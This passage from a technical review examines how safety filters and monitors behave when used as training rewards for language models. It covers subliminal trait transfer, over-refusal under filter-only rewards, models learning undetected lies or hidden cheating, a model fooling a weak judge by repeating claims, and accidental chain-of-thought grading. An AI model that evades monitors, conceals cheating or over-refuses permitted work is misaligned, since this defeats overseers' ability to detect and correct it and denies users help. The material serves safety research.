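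The paper's remedy is to run the filter on the unfinished answer every few words. If V is the filter's probability that the answer is safe up to that point, the training loss for the latest stretch of text is

V · (imitation loss) + (1 − V) · λ · (KL penalty)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model imitates stretches that score as safe and stays close to its original behaviour in the others. On the all-harmful dataset this raised the safety score from 79.2% to 89.4%, and switching to the weaker filter cost only 3.8 points instead of 22.9. It suits answers that turn harmful partway through. For a blind spot it does little, because the filter gives every stretch a high V. The paper's own upper limit on the harm that training can add includes the filter's worst-case miss rate as a separate term.

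### Traits that don't show in the text

Even a filter that made no errors would judge only what is in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

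*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in two open models. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict the numbers, and the shift also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the lists, students picked up almost none of the trait. A different model represents the same concept by a different direction, which would explain why the effect is weak between unrelated models.

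The signal can be spread too thinly across a dataset for a filter to detect, because the filter reads one item at a time. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that kept only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. No single resampled list indicates anything about animals, but in small Pythia models these lists still transferred 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals. In OLMo models, they transferred only 5% to 36% as much.

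The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, as they always do when a model trains on its own accepted outputs. Not every such round adds hidden traits, because a model that trains on a random sample of its own ordinary outputs has nothing new to learn from them and on average doesn't change. The risk arises when the model that wrote the outputs differs in some way from the model that trains on them.

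Two common practices create such a difference. One is to have the model write its outputs under an added instruction but train on them without it, as *ThinkSafe* did with refusals and as in the case of the cat-loving teacher and its student. The filter can check the instruction's intended effect, which is visible in the refusals, but any side effects on the model's other behaviour could also transfer. The other practice is to return to the original weights each round and train them on outputs from a later version. This may also transfer any other traits that version picked up, including unwanted ones.

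Researchers disagree about how much of this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training small matrices added to a frozen model, but only at some matrix sizes, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. When tested with the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), one student named the wolf 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

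Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, which is far smaller than the seven-billion-parameter model behind the wolf result. They also found that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. Among Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher showed the trait more strongly than any control student, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points.

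Nearly all of these experiments use harmless preferences such as favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual design can't tell whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or the concept merely becomes more salient to it. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), traits related to the teacher's can also increase in the student, so testing only for the expected trait could miss part of the change. For safety training, the evidence supports the modest precaution of comparing the model before and after the round on behaviour that the filter never judged, using the system prompt from training as well as others.

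### Clean training data, unsafe outputs

A model can also produce harmful outputs without training on harmful examples. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator from scratch on sets of about eight million images each. The sets differed in how many images the filter LlavaGuard had marked unsafe. The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

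| Share of training images marked unsafe | Share of generated images marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every flagged image helped but left most of the problem. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, so the models differed only when someone was trying to get unsafe content.

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images in the "0%" set. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that four different filters all accepted, which discarded another 14.7% of the set. The unsafe share of the outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. A majority of the three other filters marked just 1.0% of the original set as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues consider far too little to explain the result. Their table suggests that missed images still account for some of it. Going from 0% to 1.2%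 unsafe images in the training set added about four points to the unsafe share of the outputs, so a hidden 1.0% might explain three or four of the 16.6 points. That is close to the three points that the stricter filtering removed.

For the rest, they point to the generator's ability to combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. The part that interprets the prompt also contributes, since replacing it with a version trained for safety reduced the unsafe share from 16.6% to 9.6%. This experiment can't rule out a blind spot shared by all four filters. But LlavaGuard both cleaned the training set and judged the outputs, so the 16.6% consists of images that it does reject, and any harmful images it misses would be additional.

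Further training on clean data didn't help either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model trained on the 0% set on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four filters accepted, the unsafe share of its images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic, including the unsafe ones.

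## Choosing how the verdict enters training

How far a model drifts towards a filter's errors depends partly on how developers use the verdicts. They can use them to select training examples, sort answers into preference pairs, or set a reward. These methods differ greatly in how strongly they train the model towards outputs the filter accepts. The strongest training removes the most harm of the kinds the filter can recognise, but it can also teach the model to refuse almost everything or to produce the violations that the filter misses.

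### How hard each method searches

In the previous section's example, the model wrote openly harmful text 50% of the time, reassuring but harmful medical advice 30% of the time, and safe answers 20% of the time. Fine-tuning on the last two kinds, which the filter accepted, doubled the share of harmful advice to 60%. One round of selection can't raise it further, because it only rescales the probabilities of answers the model already gives. An accepted answer that the model gave once in 10,000 attempts would now appear twice in 10,000.

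Selecting answers by score makes training more likely to pick up the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter scores the harmful, reassuring advice slightly above the safe answers, and the model gives that advice 30% of the time. If developers sample four answers and keep the one with the highest score, they keep the harmful advice whenever it appears among the four, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. With 16 answers, the figure is 99.7%.

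Preference training on a fixed set of pairs can move the model beyond the proportions in its data, since it also makes the rejected answers less probable. But the filter never judges the new answers the model starts to give during training, so the data doesn't show which of them the filter would accept.

Reinforcement learning supplies exactly that information. Each new batch of answers comes from the updated model, so a rare answer that earns a high reward can become more common at every step. A KL penalty limits how far this goes. If π₀ is the reference model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

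π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

Suppose the reward is the filter's score, and the filter gives 0.1 to the openly harmful text, 0.95 to the reassuring advice and 0.85 to the safe answers. The formula then gives these shares:

| KL penalty β | Openly harmful | Reassuring harmful advice | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 54.0% | 29.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

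If the filter scored the safe answers at 0.95 and the harmful advice at 0.85, the weakest penalty would leave only 1% harmful advice. Weakening the penalty increases the effect of the filter's ranking, whether that ranking is right or wrong.

If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the two accepted kinds of answer get the same reward and stay at a ratio of 60 to 40 for any positive β. Soft labels may be better for retraining a filter, but using a plain verdict as the reward puts less pressure on the model to optimize for small differences in score. Without a KL penalty, this protection disappears because every mixture of accepted answers gets the full reward.

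### The filter as the only reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. One reward uses only the filter. If t is the reasoning and y the final answer,

r = 1 if the filter labels both t and y safe, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here the "controversial" label counts as not safe. The other reward, which the report calls hybrid, adds WorldPM, a separate model that scores helpfulness:

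- min(−10, WorldPM score) if the filter labels the reasoning or the answer unsafe
- min(−5, WorldPM score) if the answer is a refusal
- the WorldPM score in all other cases

The training prompts were all harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, some plain and some disguised. The team sampled eight answers to each and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since the training algorithm learns by comparing answers to the same prompt. This left 13,700 examples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

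The team judged safety with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, instead of Qwen3Guard, because a model can learn to satisfy the filter that rewards it without becoming safer. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

| | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
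| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Filter-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| Filter-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

Most of the test prompts were harmful, so a 96.6% refusal rate isn't necessarily bad. But if the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

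The model over-refused because the filter easily accepts refusals and, with no harmless prompts in training, the reward never penalized them. Kim and colleagues saw the same over-refusal in their early runs, which used only harmful prompts. Standard capability tests would hardly have revealed the problem. Without reasoning, the filter-only model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 19.1% to 19.5%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%.

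The hybrid model refused less often than the original. It gave at most 117 refusals in the whole test, so it answered at least 1,883 of the 2,000 harmful prompts in some other way. Many harmful requests do have a safe answer that isn't a refusal, such as general information or an offer of help with something related. The hybrid reward pays the model to look for one. Suppose that the filter labels a fraction p of such attempts unsafe and that the others have a helpfulness score of h. In raw rewards, and taking the −5 and −10 at face value, attempting an answer beats refusing if

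−10p + h(1 − p) > −5

With h = 0, this is true whenever p is below 50%, so the model gains by answering harmful requests even when the filter would reject nearly half of its attempts. This avoids blanket refusals but produces many answers close to the filter's decision boundary, where the filter is most likely to be wrong.

### What a gap between two judges can show

Before training, WildGuard marked 35.3% of the answers unsafe and Qwen3-235B marked 52.5%. After hybrid training without reasoning, the rates were 1.9% and 13.5%. The gap shrank from 17 to 12 percentage points, but WildGuard's possible coverage of the answers that Qwen3-235B marked unsafe also fell, from up to two thirds before training to at most 14% afterwards.

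That pattern would appear if training had shifted the remaining harm toward kinds that both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard miss. It would also appear if Qwen3-235B were simply a stricter judge, because the hybrid reward encourages borderline answers, and strict and lenient judges disagree most on those. The report's formula for the hybrid reward penalizes "unsafe" answers but doesn't specify whether "controversial" ones count. If they don't, some of the disputed answers are ones the reward was designed to allow. Results from the filter-only model can't distinguish the two explanations, because nearly all of its answers were refusals, which left the judges little to disagree about.

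The true rate of safe answers may also lie outside the range between the two figures. Both judges can accept the same harmful answer, and Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent of the filter because it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. People would have to read the answers to find the true rate. The judges disagreed on well over 200 answers, and if people labelled a random 100 of those, they could estimate the share that is harmful to within about ten percentage points.

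### Over-refusal from selected examples

Using the verdicts only to select fine-tuning data, without reinforcement learning, can also cause over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 harmful prompts disguised as role-play, hypothetical questions and the like, sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, and had three filters vote on every answer. After the vote, 2,388 prompts had both accepted and rejected answers. The researchers ranked these prompts by how often the model's answers had been harmful and fine-tuned it on the top half, with one accepted answer for each.

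A second version alternated the same examples with an equal number of harmless prompts in similar disguises, each paired with a compliant answer. Both versions were repeated with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

| | Successful attacks | Refusals, disguised harmless prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | |
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
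| Harmless prompts mixed in | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | |
| Before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Harmless prompts mixed in | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

Fine-tuning the 8B model on ordinary harmless prompts raised its refusal rate on disguised harmless prompts only from 22.4% to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts and their accepted answers. The filters may have judged all of those answers correctly, but the model still learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack, because the training set contained no disguised prompts that should have been answered.

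Mixing in harmless prompts undid about half of the damage in the 8B model and a third in the 3B model. When Gupta and colleagues still mixed in harmless prompts but used a random half of the 2,388 harmful prompts instead of the hardest half, the 8B model refused only 30.0% of the disguised harmless prompts, but 7.9% of attacks succeeded.

The refusal figures are probably more reliable than the attack figures. The same three filters chose the training answers and counted the successful attacks, so any harmful answer that at least two of them accept would go unnoticed at both stages.

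### When an undetected violation pays

When the filter's verdict is the only reward, an accepted harmful answer earns no more than an accepted harmless one. Training pushes the model toward undetected harm only if another part of the reward favours it, as a helpfulness score can when the user has asked for something harmful.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built such a conflict deliberately. Their dataset contains about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The imagined labellers prefer lies that they don't recognise. A lie detector, which reads the internal activity of a language model, sends suspicious answers to a more careful labeller who can recognise a lie. An undetected lie earns 2, a truthful answer earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the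 average reward for lying is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Lying earns more than telling the truth only if 2 − 3d > 1, or d < 1/3. A detector that catches 70% of lies should therefore be more than good enough, since lying would earn −0.1 on average.

On-policy training gave a very different result. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. When the detection rate fell below about 75%, over 85% of the trained model's answers were lies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. (The paper also gives the turning point as about 70% and, in an appendix, as about 60%. All are far above one third.)

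The calculation goes wrong because it gives every lie the same chance of detection. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches seven kinds and always misses three. Its detection rate is 70%, but a model that tells only the three missed kinds earns 2 every time. Training steers the model towards those kinds because they earn the most. Whether lying earns more than honesty depends on the detection rate for the least detectable lies the model can find during training, and an average over the lies in an old dataset doesn't measure that rate.

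### When the model became more honest

In the same study, training produced honest models under several conditions. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 22% of its answers before on-policy training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 8% afterward. Models with one billion and three billion parameters also lied at low rates after training when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

Off-policy training was much less sensitive to the detector. Cundy and Gleave used DPO on the same labels, with answers from the dataset instead of the model's own. The model lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and 15% of the time with a detector that caught 82% of lies. Lying rose gradually as detection got worse, roughly in line with how often lies were labelled as the better answer. The sudden jump appeared only when the model generated new answers during training and the highest-reward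 ones were reinforced.

A strong KL penalty also kept models honest during on-policy training. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as the penalty increased, while with the penalty coefficient β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty works only if the reference model is mostly honest, because it keeps the trained model's behavior close to the reference model's.

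Developers shouldn't treat 90% detection as a safe threshold for a filter used directly as a reward. In this study, GRPO's reward came from a second model that had learned to predict the labellers' preferences. When few lies went undetected, that model had too few examples to learn which lies would earn a high reward, and this probably helped keep the trained model honest. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model better information, the trained model switched to honesty at about 75% detection, instead of the 60% they give for the usual reward model. A filter that scores every answer directly provides even better information.

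Raising the detection rate also produces more false alarms. This detector could catch more than 99% of lies only by flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In most of the experiments, the careful labeller corrected those false alarms. In a preliminary test where the detector's verdict was final, deception was similar up to a detection rate of about 90% and then rose again, possibly because the false alarms taught the reward model more about the detector.

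### Accuracy matters less than the pattern of errors

If models exploit patterns in a detector's errors, a detector that makes more errors, but at random, could be a better training signal than an accurate one with a blind spot. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. A detector for this kind of cheating, called a monitor, reduced the reward whenever it flagged an answer.

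The real monitors included a judge model and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. They ran every setting ten times. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, both at preventing cheating and at improving the model's programming.

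When a monitor's errors are random, a model can't learn which cheats will pass, so the average reward is a good guide to what it will learn. By the paper's estimate, the average reward under the 90% accurate monitor was about 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for attempting the problem. No real filter's errors are quite this random. A simulated monitor can give two copies of the same answer different verdicts, while a real filter that has accepted a harmful answer once will normally accept it every time.

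Tests before training also failed to predict which real monitors would stay accurate during training. Four judge models started with similar accuracy, but the more capable ones lost less of it. The final model solved 19.4% of the problems when the judge was GLM 5.1 and 12.7% when it was Qwen3-235B. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, the accuracy of the other three judges, which were not used in those runs, dropped by 30% to 34%.

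Wong and colleagues then varied how the monitor affected training. They dropped flagged answers, subtracted a fixed penalty, or subtracted one proportional to the monitor's score. Stronger and more frequent penalties reduced cheating more, and weak or infrequent ones didn't stop it. But stronger penalties also made the probe's scores less reliable. When the proportional penalty had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers kept the probe's scores stable, though models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, dropping answers had no advantage over a penalty.

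Careful design could work well. In a medical chat task, the model could earn part of its reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Combining a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions reduced this behaviour by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that reward, and did not reduce correct answers. In a biography-writing task, similar changes reduced invented facts by 86.2 points with a judge but only about 9 points with a probe. All of these results come from one four-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning.

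### Larger penalties

Raising the penalty for detected violations seems like the obvious remedy. If a detected lie costs P instead of 1, lying beats the truth in Cundy and Gleave's set-up only when

d < 1 / (2 + P)

For P = 8, that lowers the break-even detection rate from a third to a tenth. But in a complete blind spot the detection rate d is zero, so no penalty for detected lies has any effect.

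Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works through a more general model in which cheating can be open or concealed. Suppose that a detected cheat loses its reward of 1, that cheating costs k, and that concealing it costs a further c. Concealed cheating then pays more than open cheating if

d(open) − d(concealed) > c

On a task with no honest solution, a model that gives up gets no reward, so concealed cheating is worse than giving up only if d(concealed) > 1 − c − k. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. Adding a penalty on top of the lost reward makes concealment even more attractive relative to open cheating. A large enough penalty can still stop both if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work, but in one of Hochberg's examples the penalty had to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

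The penalty does restore honest work on tasks the AI is confident it can solve. The theoretical model also suggests that a penalty can appear to succeed at first because concealed cheating takes time to overtake open cheating. That time grows only with the logarithm of how rare concealed cheating is at the start, so starting from 1 in 10,000 takes about twice as long as starting from 1 in 100. In simulations closer to the way language models learn, very rare concealment sometimes didn't spread within a run.

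Some training algorithms largely cancel the size of a penalty. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, points out that GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers earn 1 and the eighth earns −P, the eighth's normalized reward is −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of P. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 4 or 8, violations fell in some cases, but the agents didn't learn to check more before acting.

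Large penalties might work better with random human audits. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, argue that rare audits can be enough if the evidence survives any attempt to hide it and the agent can't predict which cases will be audited, because the developer can set the penalty as high as necessary. Developers can record every training output, so the evidence is usually available. If people read a random 1% of the accepted answers, they would produce 768 labels in a run of 76,800 outputs. With Cundy and Gleave's other rewards, a lie that the detector never catches would then earn less on average than an honest answer once P is above 98. However, the reviewers would have to recognise the lie, and GRPO's rescaling would remove most of the effect of such a large penalty. Penalties this rare and large would also make training less stable.

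### Making safe behaviour pay

Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argue that penalties do not solve the underlying problem. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. Further training may then make the model better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. They expect a better monitor to help but not to solve the problem.

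Their analysis identifies when a model has an incentive to evade a monitor, but it doesn't measure how often real training creates that incentive or how often a model then learns to evade. Cundy and Gleave's DPO models stayed mostly honest even though undetected lies were rewarded most. The amount of training matters too. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, found that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimization was light. With prolonged training, as Hochberg recounts, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent.

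Hochberg's model has two remedies that don't depend on catching concealed cheating. Developers can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the loophole, or they can reward the AI for reporting that it can't do a task honestly. The reward for reporting has to be larger than the reward for concealed cheating. Developers also have to check some of the reports, or the AI will give up on tasks it could have done.

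For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to an honest report is a refusal. The hybrid Qwen reward penalizes refusals by at least 5 points, even when the request is harmful. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using their helpfulness reward only on harmless prompts. Refusing a harmful request then gets the full reward, so the model gains nothing by giving a riskier answer. Over-refusal lowers its reward on the harmless prompts, provided these resemble the harmful ones closely enough that the model has to tell them apart.

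### Which method to use

Selection is the best choice when developers haven't yet found the filter's weak groups. A single round of selection can't make a rare kind of missed harm common unless the filter rejects nearly everything else. But selection removes less harm, because the model never learns from rejected answers.

Training on preference pairs from a fixed dataset uses the rejected answers, and in the lie-detector study it avoided the sudden switch to deception. That evidence comes from only one dataset. False rejects also do more damage with this method than with selection, so it needs a filter that produces few of them. Generating new pairs from the current model after every update would bring back much of the search that makes reinforcement learning risky.

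Reinforcement learning is the method that gains most from a good filter. In the Qwen experiment, the hybrid reward raised the share of safe answers by about 40 percentage points according to Qwen3-235B, the stricter judge, with few refusals. Reinforcement learning makes most sense when the human audit has found a high detection rate in every group and no other part of the reward favours harmful answers. Developers should start with a KL penalty strong enough to keep the model close to a human-checked reference model, and use plain verdicts unless the audit shows that the filter also ranks accepted answers correctly. They should relax the penalty only after people have read a new sample of accepted outputs. A held-out filter can give an earlier warning, but Wong and colleagues' results show that its accuracy can fall too.

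## Deciding which filters to keep out of training

When developers hold a filter out of training, they can't use it to correct the model. Suppose in the running example a second filter catches 80% of the reassuring medical advice that the first one accepts. Training on both filters' verdicts would probably remove much of that advice. But if the second filter then rejected almost nothing, developers couldn't tell whether the harm had disappeared or had shifted to kinds that both filters accept. If they hold the second filter out instead, they can still use it to measure harm, but the model keeps a fault they know about.

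Most of the debate about this choice concerns monitors for cheating or deception, many of which read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT).

### The case for keeping monitors out

Only a measurement that training hasn't influenced can show whether fewer alarms mean less misconduct or better-hidden misconduct. Cundy and Gleave advise keeping a monitor out of training, and critics of a 2026 forum essay that favoured training on more monitors insisted on this too. The critics argued that if a new signal for dangerous behaviour disappears after heavy training against it, the obvious explanation is that the behaviour is still there. Whoever wants to train on the signal should therefore bear the burden of proof.

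The critics consider chain-of-thought monitoring the best candidate to keep out of training. *CoT Monitoring* reports that reading the chain of thought can reveal cheating far better than reading actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's advice at the time to avoid strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of advanced models.

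Another worry is that a model's reasoning could gradually become less informative as developers train on it to fix ordinary product faults. It might then be of little use when they need evidence of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own aims. One critic had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training, which included examples of reasoning about safety rules. The reasoning of those earlier versions lacked the extreme repetition of odd phrases found in the later model. The critic acknowledged that this doesn't prove that training on such examples necessarily makes reasoning harder to read.

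### The case for training on several signals

The essay starts from the premise that all safety training relies on imperfect signals, such as ratings from people or a judge model. Its author thinks this has worked fairly well so far, since current chatbots are mostly helpful and honest. On this view, developers have to choose which signals to train on, and if they leave out a good one, they have to rely more on worse ones.

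The author would train on several strong and varied signals and reserve others for evaluation. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. Far fewer harmful outputs would then earn the full reward, and behaving well might be easier for a model to learn than fooling every filter. This depends on the filters having different blind spots, and the overlap between Jev and Llama Guard 3 shows that independence can't be assumed.

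The author also favours targeted corrections, such as Hochberg's remedy of fixing the loophole that rewards cheating, over penalizing the model for every alarm. The developer learns about the problem from the monitor but never includes the monitor's score in the reward. The author is more willing to train away careless work and cheating than scheming, and thinks that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

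The author accepts that held-out tests are valuable but doubts they are as essential here as in ordinary machine learning. Parents, for instance, don't usually leave some kinds of good behaviour untaught just to test whether the rest of the upbringing worked. A model may also behave badly in high-stakes situations if its training included nothing like them.

Both sides would keep some signals out of training, so they disagree mainly about how much evidence developers need before they move a signal from evaluation into training. The critics have the better argument about the chain of thought, because developers have only one and can't easily replace it. The essay's position is more convincing for filters that read finished outputs, because developers can build a new one from new human labels, although it can replace the old filter only if it makes different errors.

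### When written reasoning enters the reward by accident

Google has published an example of what this can do. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers it, and Cheng (2026) quotes its figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

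During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the reward, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

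If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. This was one small run with one comparison, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

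OpenAI has a similar policy and has also broken it by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found that several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had been trained with rewards based partly on their chains of thought. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

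The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research described one such effect in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Suppose a model mentions an aim its developers didn't intend in 0.1% of its attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those attempts. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalize about 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn to leave that aim out of its reasoning and change nothing else, and its overall monitorability score would stay the same.

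OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. It is also unclear whether so few penalties would be enough. Still, the scenario shows a gap in the evidence, because an average score can hide the loss of one important kind of warning, just as an overall detection rate can hide a blind spot.

Anthropic has had several accidents of this kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

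OpenAI still aims to keep chains of thought out of the reward. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also discusses the wider problem of how to monitor agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". The accidents suggest that a policy isn't enough without software that checks what the reward function can access.

### Monitors that got worse without being trained on

Even a monitor that has no part in the reward can lose its ability to detect misconduct. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems in which the reward depended on passing a visible test. The model could pass by writing the expected answer directly into its code, a form of cheating called hard-coding. Leaving aside a small charge for length, the reward was

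r = (1 if the code passes, 0 otherwise) − λ · suspicion

where suspicion is a monitor's score between 0 and 1. Many runs used λ = 1, and others used 0.5 or raised λ gradually from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained against one monitor at a time and tracked six. Four used a judge model, either a weak one (Haiku 3) or a strong one (DeepSeek-chat), which read either the output alone or the output with its reasoning. The other two were probes. To score a solution, the researchers ran its text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probe to that copy's internal activity. Any decline in a probe's performance therefore had to come from a change in what the trained model wrote.

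They distinguished two ways in which a monitor can fail. A model evades a monitor if its cheating gets lower suspicion scores than before, so that a threshold set before training misses more of it. A monitor degrades if its scores no longer separate cheating from honest work as well. The researchers measured separation as

d′ = (mean suspicion of cheating − mean suspicion of honest work) / standard deviation

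Suppose the mean score for cheating falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the mean for honest work stays at 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would now miss most of the cheating, but if the scores are tightly grouped, a threshold of 0.25 would still catch most of it.

The results depended on which monitor was in the reward:

- Learning to evade the weak judge in one form, such as reading only the output, usually also meant evading it in the other form.
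- Training against the weak judge also degraded the probes.
- Training against a probe degraded all four judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the error bars were wide.
- The strong judge was very hard to evade, and training against it made most of the other monitors better at recognising cheating.

In one run against the weak judge, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely fooled that judge. The strong judge still gave cheating solutions high suspicion scores, but it also began giving higher scores to honest solutions, which contained the same claims. For the version of the strong judge that read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25. This means the chance that it would score a random cheating solution above a random honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. Separation fell to about zero for the remaining monitors.

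Training more often led models to evade held-out monitors than it weakened the monitors' ability to tell harmful outputs from safe ones, so resetting the monitors' thresholds after training could restore much of their value. Developers need new human labels to do this, because a monitor's verdicts at the old threshold don't reveal which harmful outputs it now misses.

These experiments used one model, one set of problems and a few dozen runs. They provide little evidence about what happens to the other monitors when the strong judge is fooled, because it rarely was. The researchers think that training on judge models and evaluating with probes will often work. But they couldn't have predicted which combinations would cause damage, and Wong and colleagues also found that judges not used in the reward lost accuracy. Developers therefore need evidence that a particular held-out filter stays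 accurate after a particular kind of training.

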